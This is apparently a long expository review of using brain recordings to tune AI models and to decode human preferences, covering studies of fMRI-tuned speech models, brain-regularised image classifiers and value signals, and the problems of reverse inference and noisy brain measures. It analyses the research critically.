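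After tuning, Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT predicted activity in the language regions about 30% better on a story neither had trained on. Whisper did not improve significantly there, and no model improved in the primary auditory regions. The scores are correlations divided by each voxel's noise ceiling. If the ceiling is a share of variance, as the paper describes it, the correlations should be divided by its square root. Without the square root, a perfect model would score about 1.6 instead of 1 at a ceiling of 0.4. This matters little for comparing the models, because the divisor at each voxel is the same for all of them.

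Moussa and colleagues then tested the models on six tasks, such as transcribing speech, identifying its sounds and working out which of 46 actions a spoken request calls for. The tuned models beat the originals on every task except recognising emotion in a voice, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The paper shows the sizes of the gains only in charts. For every task but transcription, the scores are averages over the model's layers, so some of the gain may come from layers that nobody would choose for the task.

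The controls are the strongest part of the study. Moussa and colleagues repeated the tuning with other targets in place of the matching fMRI.

| Training target | What it tests | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI from the wrong moments of the stories | Whether any brain data would help | Generally worse than the original model |
| Features of a speech model with 800 million parameters | Whether fMRI is better than a rich artificial target | Equal to the original or better, but generally worse than brain-tuning |
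| The audio alone | Whether more practice on the stories is enough | About the same as the original |
| Features of the text models GPT-2 and Llama 2 | Whether the models lacked information about meaning | Better than the original on two tasks |

The failure of the mismatched fMRI is good evidence that the content of the recordings mattered. However, the Llama 2 target, which requires no brain scans, did slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. One task was identifying speech sounds, and the other was classifying sentences as coming from a set written to reveal dialect, a set written to cover many sounds, or neither. Moussa and colleagues infer that the tasks depend on meaning because a text model's features helped with them, but the categories describe sounds.

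The gains were also smaller for larger models. A tuned HuBERT with 90 million parameters came close to an untuned one with 320 million, both at the tasks and at predicting brain activity. Brain-tuning may therefore teach a small model what a larger one has already learned from more data. The gains also shrank with less fMRI data, so more of it might help larger models.

Later work has mostly examined how well the match to brain activity generalizes. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* applies the same method and relates the tuned models to the order in which the brain processes speech. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) tunes a single model on recordings from several participants, converted to a common format. According to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves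 prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), tuning on fMRI also improves predictions of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which suggests that the models learn more than the quirks of the blood flow that fMRI measures.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, also did the reverse and trained models to match the brain badly. They used versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama with at most about a billion parameters. A small network attached to each model learned to predict fMRI readings from the model's features, while training changed those features to make the predictions fail. The models also kept training on word prediction with the same text. As a control, they trained other models the same way but with the fMRI images in shuffled order. They then compared the two sets of models on more than 200 language datasets and counted how often one was significantly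 better.

The mismatched models performed worse than the controls overall, most clearly on grammar and meaning, although the results for GPT-2 were weak. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for good language ability. But brain activity during reading depends on the words and grammar of the text, so a model that has to remove whatever predicts this activity will also lose information about words and grammar. Its worse performance doesn't show that it has to process language as humans do.

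They also tuned models towards the brain, and these models outperformed the shuffled controls in every combination of model and dataset. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recordings, because the two groups were also trained in opposite directions. The controls were trained to make predictions of shuffled images fail, while the tuned models were trained to make predictions of real images succeed. The brain-tuned models outperformed the original models in most settings but did worse in some, and these counts don't measure the size of the gains.

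### Image classifiers and adversarial images

An adversarial image contains changes that are too small for a person to notice but make an image classifier give a wrong answer. People are much harder to fool, so several groups have tried to make classifiers more robust by copying how brains respond to images. Researchers call this neural regularisation, because the brain data constrain what the network learns while it trains on its main task.

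Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to mice and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. They matched the classifier to how similar the mouse's responses to any two images were, instead of to the activity of single neurons. For images $i$ and $j$, the extra term in the loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = \big[\text{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}) - \text{arctanh}(S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij})\big]^2,$$

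where each $S$ is a similarity between −1 and 1. If the network represents two pictures with a similarity of 0.8 and the mouse's neurons with 0.5, the loss is (1.10 − 0.55)², or about 0.30, and training pulls the network's representations of the two pictures apart. Li and colleagues did not use the raw recordings. They first trained a separate network to predict the neurons' responses and took the similarities from its predictions, which are less noisy. With raw recordings, the improvement was much smaller.

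On images with heavy random noise, the mouse-matched network was right about 50% of the time and the ordinary one about 20%. For adversarial images, the table shows the smallest change that fooled the network, as a median over 1,000 images, so larger numbers mean a more robust network.

| Similarity target | Largest change to any pixel | Overall change (Euclidean distance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
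| Features of another image classifier | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Shuffled similarities, which no longer reflect which pictures the mouse saw as alike, produced about half of the gain. The gain was also small, because if brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0034 is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in a typical image file. Adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial images to the training data, reached 0.029 on the same measure, more than eight times as much. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training protects poorly against kinds of change it did not include, whereas their network improved on several measures.

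Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the image similarities computed from mouse recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the similarities of the raw pixels. They therefore replaced the mouse data with a rule. The target similarity for two images is almost 1 if their pixel similarity is above a threshold such as 0.8, almost −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. Against random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack, networks trained on this rule became as robust as networks matched to the mouse data. Neither approach helped against a third kind of attack. The rule could thus replace the mouse recordings, although the recordings had led the researchers to it.

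In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) matched networks to recordings from a late stage of the macaque visual system. The networks became more resistant to adversarial attacks and made mistakes more like those of people. The second result matters for alignment because it concerns behaviour. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) also reports that using monkey recordings made networks more robust, and that when the networks made mistakes, they more often chose the right broad category.

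In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify about 15,000 photographs and to predict the EEG that each photograph evoked. The EEG came from ten people and needed no surgery to record. The networks became modestly more robust to adversarial attacks. Training on shuffled or random EEG also helped, though less than real EEG. Across 720 networks, those that predicted the EEG better were also more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. But these networks came from only 24 designs, and designs that combined two particular stages of the network tended to do well on both measures, so the design may explain part of the correlation.

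In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the macaque visual cortex than ordinary networks were, which also weakens the link between robustness and brain-like processing. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) raises the possibility that such networks are already as robust as biological neurons. If so, copying the neurons could not make them more robust.

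### Brain recordings of moral judgement

The experiments above concern hearing, reading and seeing. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing values. It used fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4. The scenarios included accidental and intentional wrongs, so the judgements depended partly on the character's intentions.

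Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four BERT-related language models on these recordings, on the ETHICS benchmark, or on both. In the part of ETHICS they used, the model judges whether an action is wrong by ordinary standards, and guessing scores about 50%. They also computed a brain score, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The table shows averages over repeated runs.

| Model | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI | Brain score before tuning | Brain score after ETHICS and fMRI |
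|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Training on ETHICS improved the models' answers to ETHICS questions, but adding fMRI gave no consistent improvement. The differences in the table are unreliable. For example, the 11-point drop for DeBERTa compares nine runs with three, and some runs of the same model scored near 50% while others reached about 90%. The brain scores hardly changed, and their standard deviations were around 0.1. They were no better in regions associated with moral reasoning than in visual regions, which served as a control because the researchers did not expect an improvement there.

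The tuning never made the models match the brain better, which Karpov and colleagues blame mainly on the small amount of data, so their result doesn't show whether recordings of moral judgement could improve a model. Success would not have guaranteed good behaviour, because a model that predicts a person's brain activity during a moral judgement, or labels actions as most people would, may still act badly when it has a task to complete.

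### From brain-like to safe

Merlin and Toneva cite the NeuroAI roadmap for the idea that brain-aligned language models may be safer and more trustworthy. The best argument for this idea is that such models may generalise better from human feedback. People can rate only a limited number of examples, and a model has to infer which feature people were rating. If it represents situations with the same concepts as the raters, it is more likely to pick the feature they had in mind.

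An example with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose raters condemn stories in which someone deliberately injures another person and approve of stories in which nobody gets hurt. Intent and injury always occur together in these stories, so you can't tell from the ratings which one matters. A simple model that starts out neutral learns to rely on each feature in proportion to the square of how strongly it represents that feature. If it represents injury with strength 3 and intent with strength 1, then 9/10 of its condemnation comes from injury, and it will condemn an accident almost as harshly as an assault. If the strengths are reversed, it will condemn an accident only a tenth as harshly as an assault, even though it learned from the same ratings.

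Brain-tuning would help if it strengthened the features that people rely on. There is some evidence that recordings can convey concepts: Guo and colleagues describe work by Khosla and others in which networks trained to predict activity in a face-responsive brain region became able to detect faces, without training on such images. Human similarity judgements, which need no scanner, have also helped vision models learn from few examples. But none of the brain-tuning studies above tested whether a model generalised better from people's preferences.

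The case supports the conclusion that a model that shares people's concepts can learn from their feedback more efficiently, whatever the feedback rewards, but not that the model would be safe. In the calculation, the ratings determine whether the model condemns deliberate injury or seeks it out, and a brain-like representation would make either lesson equally easy to teach. A model can represent a situation as people do without wanting what they want. If it understood people better, it could also manipulate them better, just as a con artist relies on an accurate idea of what the victim believes and fears.

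Human brains are also a doubtful standard, since people with normal brains commit fraud, bully colleagues and take part in massacres. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* warns that if the recorded person held conscious or unconscious racial biases, a network trained on the recordings could acquire them. It would be hard for developers to avoid this by taking only concepts from the brain and values from explicit feedback, because the two are hard to separate. If listeners react to people from a certain group as they react to a threat, brain-tuning would make the model's features for the group more like its features for threats. Ratings that teach the model to avoid threats would then also teach it to avoid the group, even if no rater had mentioned the group.

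Matching brain activity also does not guarantee that a model will behave like a person. The loss for brain-tuning only requires that a weighted sum of the model's features predict the recording. Li and colleagues note that very different representations can meet this requirement because the weights compensate for the differences, so they matched similarities instead. A model could also meet it with features that have little influence on its answers. The recordings in the speech studies come from people who listened to stories without choosing anything. Moussa and colleagues tuned on regions for language and hearing and did not target those associated with reward and value.

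Researchers could test the defenders' case directly with existing models. They would take a language model and three tuned versions of it, one tuned on matching brain recordings, one on mismatched recordings and one on a larger model's features. They would train a reward model on top of each, using the same few hundred preference pairs, and compare the results on cases where the obvious features no longer occur together, such as accidental injuries after training on deliberate ones. If the brain-tuned version did best, shared concepts would have helped the reward model learn more from the same amount of human feedback. If the version tuned on a larger model's features did equally well, developers could get the same benefit without brain recordings.

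## What brain activity reveals about a person's preferences

Donoso's first method would take part of a model's reward from activity in brain regions associated with value. Neuroscientists have strong evidence for such regions, and the two best established are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, a small area deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) refers to more than 200 datasets in which activity in these areas rises with the value people place on things as different as food, lottery tickets, charitable donations and political options. An fMRI scanner can record both areas, but cheap headsets are poorly suited to recording them.

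### Predicting choices from passive viewing

In most of that research, people made choices inside the scanner, and a developer who can see a choice has little use for the accompanying brain signal. The signal would be more useful if it also appeared when someone was only looking or reading. Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) tested this with 12 people in *Choice from Non-Choice*. They first located each person's value areas by comparing brain activity when the person won and lost money. The participants then looked at pictures of 20 goods, including DVDs, books, posters and lottery tickets, without knowing that they would later have to choose between them. After the scan, they chose between every pair twice. The researchers ranked the goods by the activity each had evoked and predicted that the person would choose the higher-ranked one.

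Predictions based on prefrontal activity were right for 56% of choices, and those based on activity in the striatum were right for 55%. A visual area at the back of the brain, used as a control, gave 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose with the gap in ranking between the two goods, reaching 83% for the top- and bottom-ranked goods, but that figure comes from 12 pairs, one per person.

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, used activity from the whole brain instead of two areas. Seventeen people who had not eaten for four hours looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. They were then unexpectedly asked to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with every snack in exactly one pair. For each person, a statistical model learned from 48 of the pairs which activity went with the chosen snacks, then predicted the choices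 in the other two. It was right 61.3% of the time on average.

The model predicted choices significantly better than chance for 9 of the 17 people, with 68% accuracy among them, but not for the other 8. Luck alone typically moves a score based on 50 choices by about 7 points, so 68% is probably too high even for those nine. The model's confidence was still informative for them. When its predicted probability for a snack rose by 10 points, they chose that snack about 8 points more often.

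These predictions provide very little information. A choice between two snacks has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a prediction that is right 61.3% of the time removes 0.037 bits of it. Over 50 choices, that adds up to about 2 bits from a person who looked at pictures for 55 minutes.

### Brain data compared with asking

Smith and colleagues did not establish how much brain data adds to what people could have said about the snacks. Data from an experiment by Levy and colleagues allow part of that comparison. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted the choices in that experiment, according to a reanalysis by Webb and colleagues.

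| Information | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Ranking of the goods by prefrontal activity | 56% |
| Prefrontal activity, with a model fitted to each person | 60% |
| Price and average Amazon rating | 65% |
| Prefrontal activity, price and rating | 71% |
| The person's own choice on the other occasion | 91% |

The 60% is less of an improvement than it seems, because the gain over 56% comes from three of the 12 people, for whom the fitted model assumed a preference for goods that evoked less activity. The 71% is more encouraging, because it shows that the scans contained information about the individual that price and public ratings did not. But price and public ratings describe the average customer. Nobody asked the participants how much they wanted each item, and their answers would probably have predicted their choices better than an Amazon rating did.

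The last row comes from the repeated choices, which differed in 9.3% of pairs. Knowing one choice therefore removes about 0.55 bits of uncertainty about the other, more than 50 times as much as a prediction that is right 56% of the time. The scans cost roughly $50,000.

Webb and colleagues blame measurement error for most of the weakness. Their model assumes that the probability of choosing good $i$ over good $j$ depends on the difference between their values, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but with a bell curve in place of the logistic one:

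$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v_i - v_j}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the value represented in the brain, $\sigma$ is the natural variability of people's choices, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A scanner measures $v$ with error, which makes the fitted model's predictions too close to 50%. Five of the goods were lottery tickets that paid between $10 and $30 half the time, and people always chose a ticket with a larger prize over the $10 one. Yet with the prefrontal signal, the uncorrected model raised the predicted chance of choosing the larger prize by only about 2%. A partial correction for the measurement error increased this to about 10%, which is still far too low.

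When two goods evoked similar prefrontal activity, people were more likely to change their minds when they chose again. Differences in activity therefore reflect the strength of a preference as well as its direction, whereas a single choice shows only the direction. Raters could also indicate a weak preference by reporting that they are torn.

*Machines learn neuromarketing* (Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of whether brain data improves on asking people what they prefer. It recorded EEG from 33 people as they watched commercials for six food products, and used the data from 31. The participants filled in a standard marketing questionnaire and then chose between the products. A model that used both EEG and the questionnaire distinguished people's most preferred product from their least preferred one 68.5% of the time, about 4 points better than the questionnaire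 alone. With 31 people, 4 points is equivalent to classifying the products of one or two more people correctly. Hakim and colleagues found only two earlier EEG studies that had checked whether EEG improved on self-reports, and one of those found that it did not.

They also report that EEG reduced the error in predicting preferences for all six products from 2.39 to 1.91. If the scale was the ranking from 1 to 6, a model with no information could have given every product the middle rank of 3.5 and had an error of 1.71, lower than both results. A summary from the Rotterdam School of Management describes a similar gain with film trailers, where adding EEG to people's stated preferences improved a model's fit to the films they chose to take home. That is weaker evidence than better predictions of new choices would be.

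None of these comparisons supports replacing people's answers with brain data. The case for adding brain data to those answers is stronger, but the gains are small and the questionnaires are weak. Asking people which product they would take is simpler than either approach.

### Forecasting what other people will choose

Brain data has done better at neuroforecasting, in which researchers scan a small group and use their average response to predict how a much larger population will behave. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists such forecasts for music, advertisements, small loans, crowdfunding, news summaries and videos. According to *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, one early study linked activity in the two value regions to the popularity of songs over the three years after the scans.

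Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, compared such forecasts with ones based on the scanned people's own choices. They reused scans of 32 people deciding whether to fund 36 film projects and 33 people watching 32 YouTube videos. They then asked 2,956 other people online to choose between the film projects, and 992 others whether they wanted to keep watching the videos. The table shows how much of the variation in online popularity each forecast explained.

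| Data from the scanned group | Film projects | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Their choices | 10% | 0.5% |
| Their brain activity | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 31% | 23% |

Nearly all of the brain's contribution came from the nucleus accumbens in the first seconds of looking. Prefrontal activity had predicted people's own choices but did not forecast the online group's. Genevsky and colleagues explain this with a model in which the value $U$ of option $o$ to person $i$ has two parts:

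$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}.$$

$V_{ao}$ is an emotional reaction that most people share, and $V_{io}$ is particular to the person, such as a memory or a practical concern. The accumbens would then mostly reflect the shared part, and the prefrontal cortex would add the personal part. In support of this, accumbens responses were more alike across people than prefrontal responses.

Although thousands of people took part online, the evidence is limited because each forecast has only 36 or 32 items to predict. For the film projects, the coefficients for brain activity and for choices differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the advantage of brain activity could be due to chance. The advantage is clearer for the videos. The scanned group also decided whether to spend their own money on one film, while the online group picked the better of two. Asking 32 people the online question might have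 worked better than scanning them. The online choices had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.24 with what had happened on the real websites.

The scanned people were mostly in their twenties. For the film projects, their choices predicted the choices of the online participants most like them better than those of the participants least like them, while their accumbens activity predicted both groups' choices about equally well. If this result holds up, using such a signal could reduce a common problem for AI developers, who often rely on a small and unrepresentative group of raters.

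But this signal carries over because it leaves out what makes one person's judgement different from another's. A developer who rewarded it would train a chatbot on first reactions that most people share. In the video experiment, researchers forecast whether people wanted to keep watching, which is close to the goal that YouTube had to supplement with satisfaction surveys. Genevsky and colleagues also expect other brain regions to matter more when people try to avoid something bad, for example by buying insurance. Accumbens activity may therefore be a poor guide to the value of a warning.

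### Reverse inference

Experiments that show people rewards and find activity in the striatum establish how likely the activity is, given a reward. Someone who wants to use the activity as a reward for an AI system needs to know how likely it is that the person found something rewarding, given the activity. Reading a mental state off a brain response in this way is reverse inference. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

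$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{reward})\,P(\text{reward}) + P(\text{active} \mid \text{other})\,P(\text{other})}.$$

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of the cases in which a person finds something rewarding and in 40% of other cases, and that 30% of all cases are rewarding. The probability of reward given activity is then (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52, or 46%. This is higher than the initial 30%, but the person is still more likely not to be finding something rewarding.

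The strength of the inference depends on how selective the region is, meaning how many times more often it is active with reward than without. Here the ratio is 2. To reach a 90% probability of reward from the same starting point, the ratio would have to be 21, so a region active in 80% of rewarding cases would have to be active in fewer than 4% of the others. A large and reliable response to reward isn't enough if the region also responds to other things.

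Brain regions that respond to value also respond to other things. Levy and colleagues identified such regions by comparing wins with losses, and acknowledge that their task could not separate the value of a win from its surprise. Either a good idea or an absurd mistake in a chatbot's answer might surprise a reader, so a response to surprise alone would not show whether the reader liked the answer.

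Researchers have three replies to this problem. One is to decode the whole pattern of activity instead of a single region. If five regions each had the example's ratio of 2 and responded independently, the combined ratio would be 32, and the probability of reward would rise from 30% to 93%. Real regions are far from independent, so the gain is smaller. Smith and colleagues also found that a decoder has to be tested on examples that share nothing with its training data.

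The researchers had first given ten other participants 200 random pairs of snacks, so the same snack could appear in both the training and test pairs. Accuracy was well over 80%, which seemed suspiciously high. Among about 45,000 voxels, there is probably one that responds only to pretzels. If a person usually chose pretzels in the training pairs, the model would learn that activity in this voxel meant "chosen" and would then predict correctly without measuring value. They excluded these ten people from the individual predictions and put each snack in only one pair for everyone else. A decoder trained on chatbot answers could learn to recognise a topic or writing style in the same way.

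Decoders can also succeed by using something related to value rather than value itself. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy. The predictive patterns came from a region involved in healthy food choices and one involved in vision, so the decoder may have responded partly to how the packages looked. This matters a great deal for optimising the signal, though not for predicting sales of those packages.

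Another reply is that a well-designed task rules out most of the alternatives. A hungry person looking at pictures of snacks has few reasons to show activity in the striatum other than wanting a snack. If the region is active in only 10% of the other mental states that the task allows, the probability in the example rises from 46% to 77%. This is a good defence of laboratory studies, but it is much weaker for someone reading a chatbot's answer, who may be curious, relieved, amused, offended or distracted. The inference becomes less reliable as the setting gets closer to the one in which developers would use it.

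The remaining reply is to use brain signatures, which are sets of weights over many voxels that researchers fit on one group and then apply unchanged to new people. Because the weights are fixed, researchers cannot reinterpret the activity after the fact, and a signature that works on new people cannot depend on one person's quirks. Smith and colleagues used a similar method for value, fitting a model to one group's average responses and using it to predict, with moderate success, how much another group would value different snacks.

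A brain signature for value could work on thousands of new people and still respond to other states. Researchers therefore have to test it on the states most easily confused with value, such as surprise, relief and recognition of one's own name. If the signature were used to train chatbots, they would also have to test it on the feeling of being flattered.

### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Even a brain signal that responded only to value could reflect wanting, liking or endorsing. Wanting is the pull towards something, and it shows in what a person reaches for. Liking is the pleasure of having it. Endorsing is the judgement, on reflection, that it is good to have it or to want it. A person who wants a snack usually also likes and endorses it, so an experiment with snacks can hardly separate the three. They diverge in addiction. The smoker mentioned earlier, who craves a cigarette but wants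 to quit, may also get little pleasure from smoking it.

The table gives some other cases where they may differ.

| Case | Wanting | Liking | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cigarette, for a smoker trying to quit | Strong | Weak | No |
| Another hour of short videos at midnight | Strong | Moderate | No |
| Exercises after a knee operation | None | None | Yes |
| A dish someone ordered reluctantly and enjoyed | Weak | Strong | Yes |
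| Accurate criticism of a speech the night before | None | None | Probably |

The neural signals in this section are closest to wanting, because researchers identified and tested them by how well they match choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* explains that economists long suspected that people compute values before they choose, but could measure those values only from the choices. Neurons whose activity follows the values inferred from choices offer a separate measure, which researchers can then use on its own. But this measure is still defined by the choices used to identify it, so if a person on a diet takes the crisps, a model that predicted the crisps counts as correct.

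There is some evidence that the signals also reflect liking. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the age of paintings, faces and houses, and activity in the value regions matched how much they later said they liked each one. But liking a picture is different from enjoying a meal, and in the experiments with snacks and consumer goods, researchers scanned people before they received anything they had chosen. In the video experiment, researchers scanned people as they watched, but based their forecasts only on activity from the first four seconds. The researchers in these experiments did not ask anyone a week later whether they were glad of the choice, so the results provide no direct evidence about whether people endorse their choices.

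Prefrontal activity is a better candidate for a sign of endorsement than accumbens activity. Genevsky and colleagues associate it with weighing memories, context and future consequences. The timing fits this too. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, the crowdfunding experiment whose scans they reused, accumbens activity was higher from the start of the presentation for projects that people went on to fund, while prefrontal activity was higher only in the later part. But the whole presentation lasted eight seconds, which is long enough to combine a first impression with a few practical concerns, but not to check whether an argument holds or find out whether a plan works.

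Economists have faced a version of the question of which of the three an AI system should serve. Smith and colleagues note that answers to hypothetical questions lean towards options that people see as more virtuous. For example, someone may say they would take the fruit and then take the crisps. For a shop deciding what to stock, that answer is wrong, and a brain signal that predicts the crisps corrects it. For an assistant planning the person's meals, the answer may be the better guide, because it states how they would like to eat. But it may also be an attempt to impress the experimenter. A brain signal calibrated on choices will indicate that the person prefers the crisps, whichever explanation is right.

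Requiring a person's endorsement, or considered approval, every time has drawbacks. It would make a music recommender tiresome to use. People may also endorse what their family or employer expects of them, and someone has to decide how much reflection is enough. But wanting and liking are poor substitutes for endorsement when an answer affects a person's health, money or beliefs about the world, since a flattering answer to a bad business plan, for example, would score well on both.

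Developers therefore have to choose whether a decoder should detect wanting or endorsement before they calibrate it, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Choices are the easiest labels to collect, but a decoder calibrated on them detects wanting. To detect endorsement, developers would need to use judgements that people make later, with more information. Nobody yet knows whether brain activity during a craving differs between smokers who will regret the cigarette and those who won't.

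### From how much to why

Suppose the nervous presenter from the earlier example prefers an answer because it honestly says the talk is too long. To learn this from a brain recording, a system would have to establish that the presenter noticed the statement, believed it, and valued its honesty more than they disliked the criticism. A value signal gives at most the overall value the presenter placed on the answer.

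*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* tested whether brain activity reflects only the total value of an option or also the parts that make it up. In its example, someone may value a small, tasty steak and a larger, less tasty one equally, but for different reasons. Activity in reward regions followed how much people preferred a combination of goods, but did not change between different combinations that they valued equally. Similarly, suppose warmth contributes 0.8 and honesty 0.2 to the value a reader places on one chatbot answer, and the reverse for another. Both answers have a total value of 1, so the signal would be the same for both.

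Explicit feedback has this problem too, since marking one answer as better doesn't explain why. Reward models get around it by learning from many pairs of answers in which warmth and honesty vary separately. If people keep choosing honest answers whether or not they are warm, the model learns that honesty matters. A value signal wouldn't explain the preference either. It could supply the same kind of evidence, but each recording would be far noisier than a deliberate choice.

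Reasons are harder to decode than intensity partly because researchers lack reliable labels for them. When a person chooses between two snacks, the choice shows which one they valued more. The only record of a reason is usually the person's own explanation, and people aren't always right about why they prefer something. Researchers would need explanations they trust to train a decoder, but they could give those explanations to the reward model directly.

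Noise is another obstacle. Levy and colleagues showed each picture 12 times, and averaging over 12 viewings reduces random noise by a factor of about 3.5. A picture of a book can evoke much the same response each time, but an argument can't, because a person rereading it already knows where it leads and whether they accept it. There are also far more possible reasons to tell apart than points on a single scale from low to high, because a reason combines several things, such as what the statement was, whether it was true and why that mattered.

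Decoders can recover some of the content of what a person is reading from brain activity. In the search experiments by Ye and colleagues, fMRI recordings contained some information about the text's meaning. A chatbot that wrote the text already has that information, but it doesn't have information about how the reader reacted to a particular statement.

The timing of the value signal might provide part of that link. At 250 milliseconds a word, a reader covers about eight words during one two-second scan, so researchers who allow for the delay in blood flow could in principle see at which sentence the signal rose. Eye trackers do this more precisely, for single words. The timing might show that the presenter reacted at the sentence about the talk's length. Interpreting that reaction would still require reverse inference, though on a smaller scale, because the signal could have risen from surprise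 or embarrassment.

Researchers could separate these explanations by writing a true and a false version of the sentence and showing both to some readers who know the facts and some who do not. If the signal responds to honesty, it should be higher for the true version among readers who know the facts. The other readers cannot tell the versions apart, so their brains would respond to both in the same way. Honesty depends on what the author believes, and truth on the facts, but the reader's brain contains only an opinion about each. A reader's considered judgement would often differ from the first one because the reader has since learned something, such as that a figure in the answer was invented, and a recording made before then cannot contain the reaction to it.

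## Noise, repeatability and differences between people

Even if a brain signal responds to how much someone values an answer, developers can use it only if a second recording of the same person gives roughly the same reading. To label data cheaply, they also need a decoder that works on people who weren't in its training data. Most recordings don't meet both requirements.

### How much of a reading is noise

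Psychologists define reliability as the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences and not from error, according to *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task*. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}},$$

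where $\sigma^2_{\text{people}}$ is the variance of people's typical readings and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of one person's readings around their own typical value. If these are 4 and 6, the ICC is 0.4. The review *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* (Lopez, Monachino and colleagues, 2023) uses a common scale on which values below 0.4 are poor, 0.4 to 0.59 fair, 0.6 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

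Noise weakens any correlation between a signal and something else. If the errors are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{signal}}\,R_{\text{preference}}},$$

where each $R$ is a reliability. Take a signal with a reliability of 0.4, a preference measure with 0.9, and a true correlation of 0.5. The observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.36, or 0.3, so the signal seems to explain 9% of the variation in preferences instead of 25%. Even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only 0.6.

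The ICC describes how well a measure ranks people, but a preference pair compares two answers for one person. Suppose Ana's signal is 8 for the warm answer and 6 for the brisk one, while Ben's is 3 and 1. If Ana's readings are high because her skull is thin, the signal can't show whether she likes the answers more than Ben does, but it still puts the two answers in the right order for each of them. For this reason, Lopez and colleagues leave comparisons within one person out of their review. Published ICCs are therefore most relevant to proposals that compare people, such as training AI systems on the measured well-being of a large population. They are an indirect guide for preference pairs, because they show how much a reading changes when the person and the task stay the same.

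### Reliability estimates

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate for fMRI, a low average ICC of 0.397 across 90 experiments with 1,008 participants. Brain measures are also less reliable than behaviour recorded at the same time. In *The YOUth cohort study*, people did a task that required them to hold back a response, and the average ICC was 0.85 for the behavioural measures but 0.44 and 0.52 for the brain measures. Brain responses to errors had higher ICCs, from 0.52 to 0.77, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Neural Correlates of Response Inhibition and Error Monitoring*, but this range covers only the regions that reached statistical significance, which leaves out the unreliable ones.

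Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied to Elliott and colleagues that fMRI can be highly reliable, depending on what researchers measure. An earlier version of their reply, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, attributes the low average reliability to small samples, the choice of tasks and the dated practice of averaging activity over one region. Models that combine many voxels reached ICCs above 0.75 over short intervals in eight studies of pain and in one study of emotional images with more than 300 people. This is statistically expected, because noise that differs from voxel to voxel partly cancels when a model adds up thousands of voxels.

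The reply shows that a low ICC is not a fixed property of the scanner, but it is less reassuring about preferences. The pain studies tested a brain signature that researchers had already established for pain, and Han, Ashar and colleagues (2021) examined it in 295 people who received painful stimuli. Nobody has a comparable signature for preferring one paragraph to another, and a paragraph affects a reader much less than a painful stimulus does.

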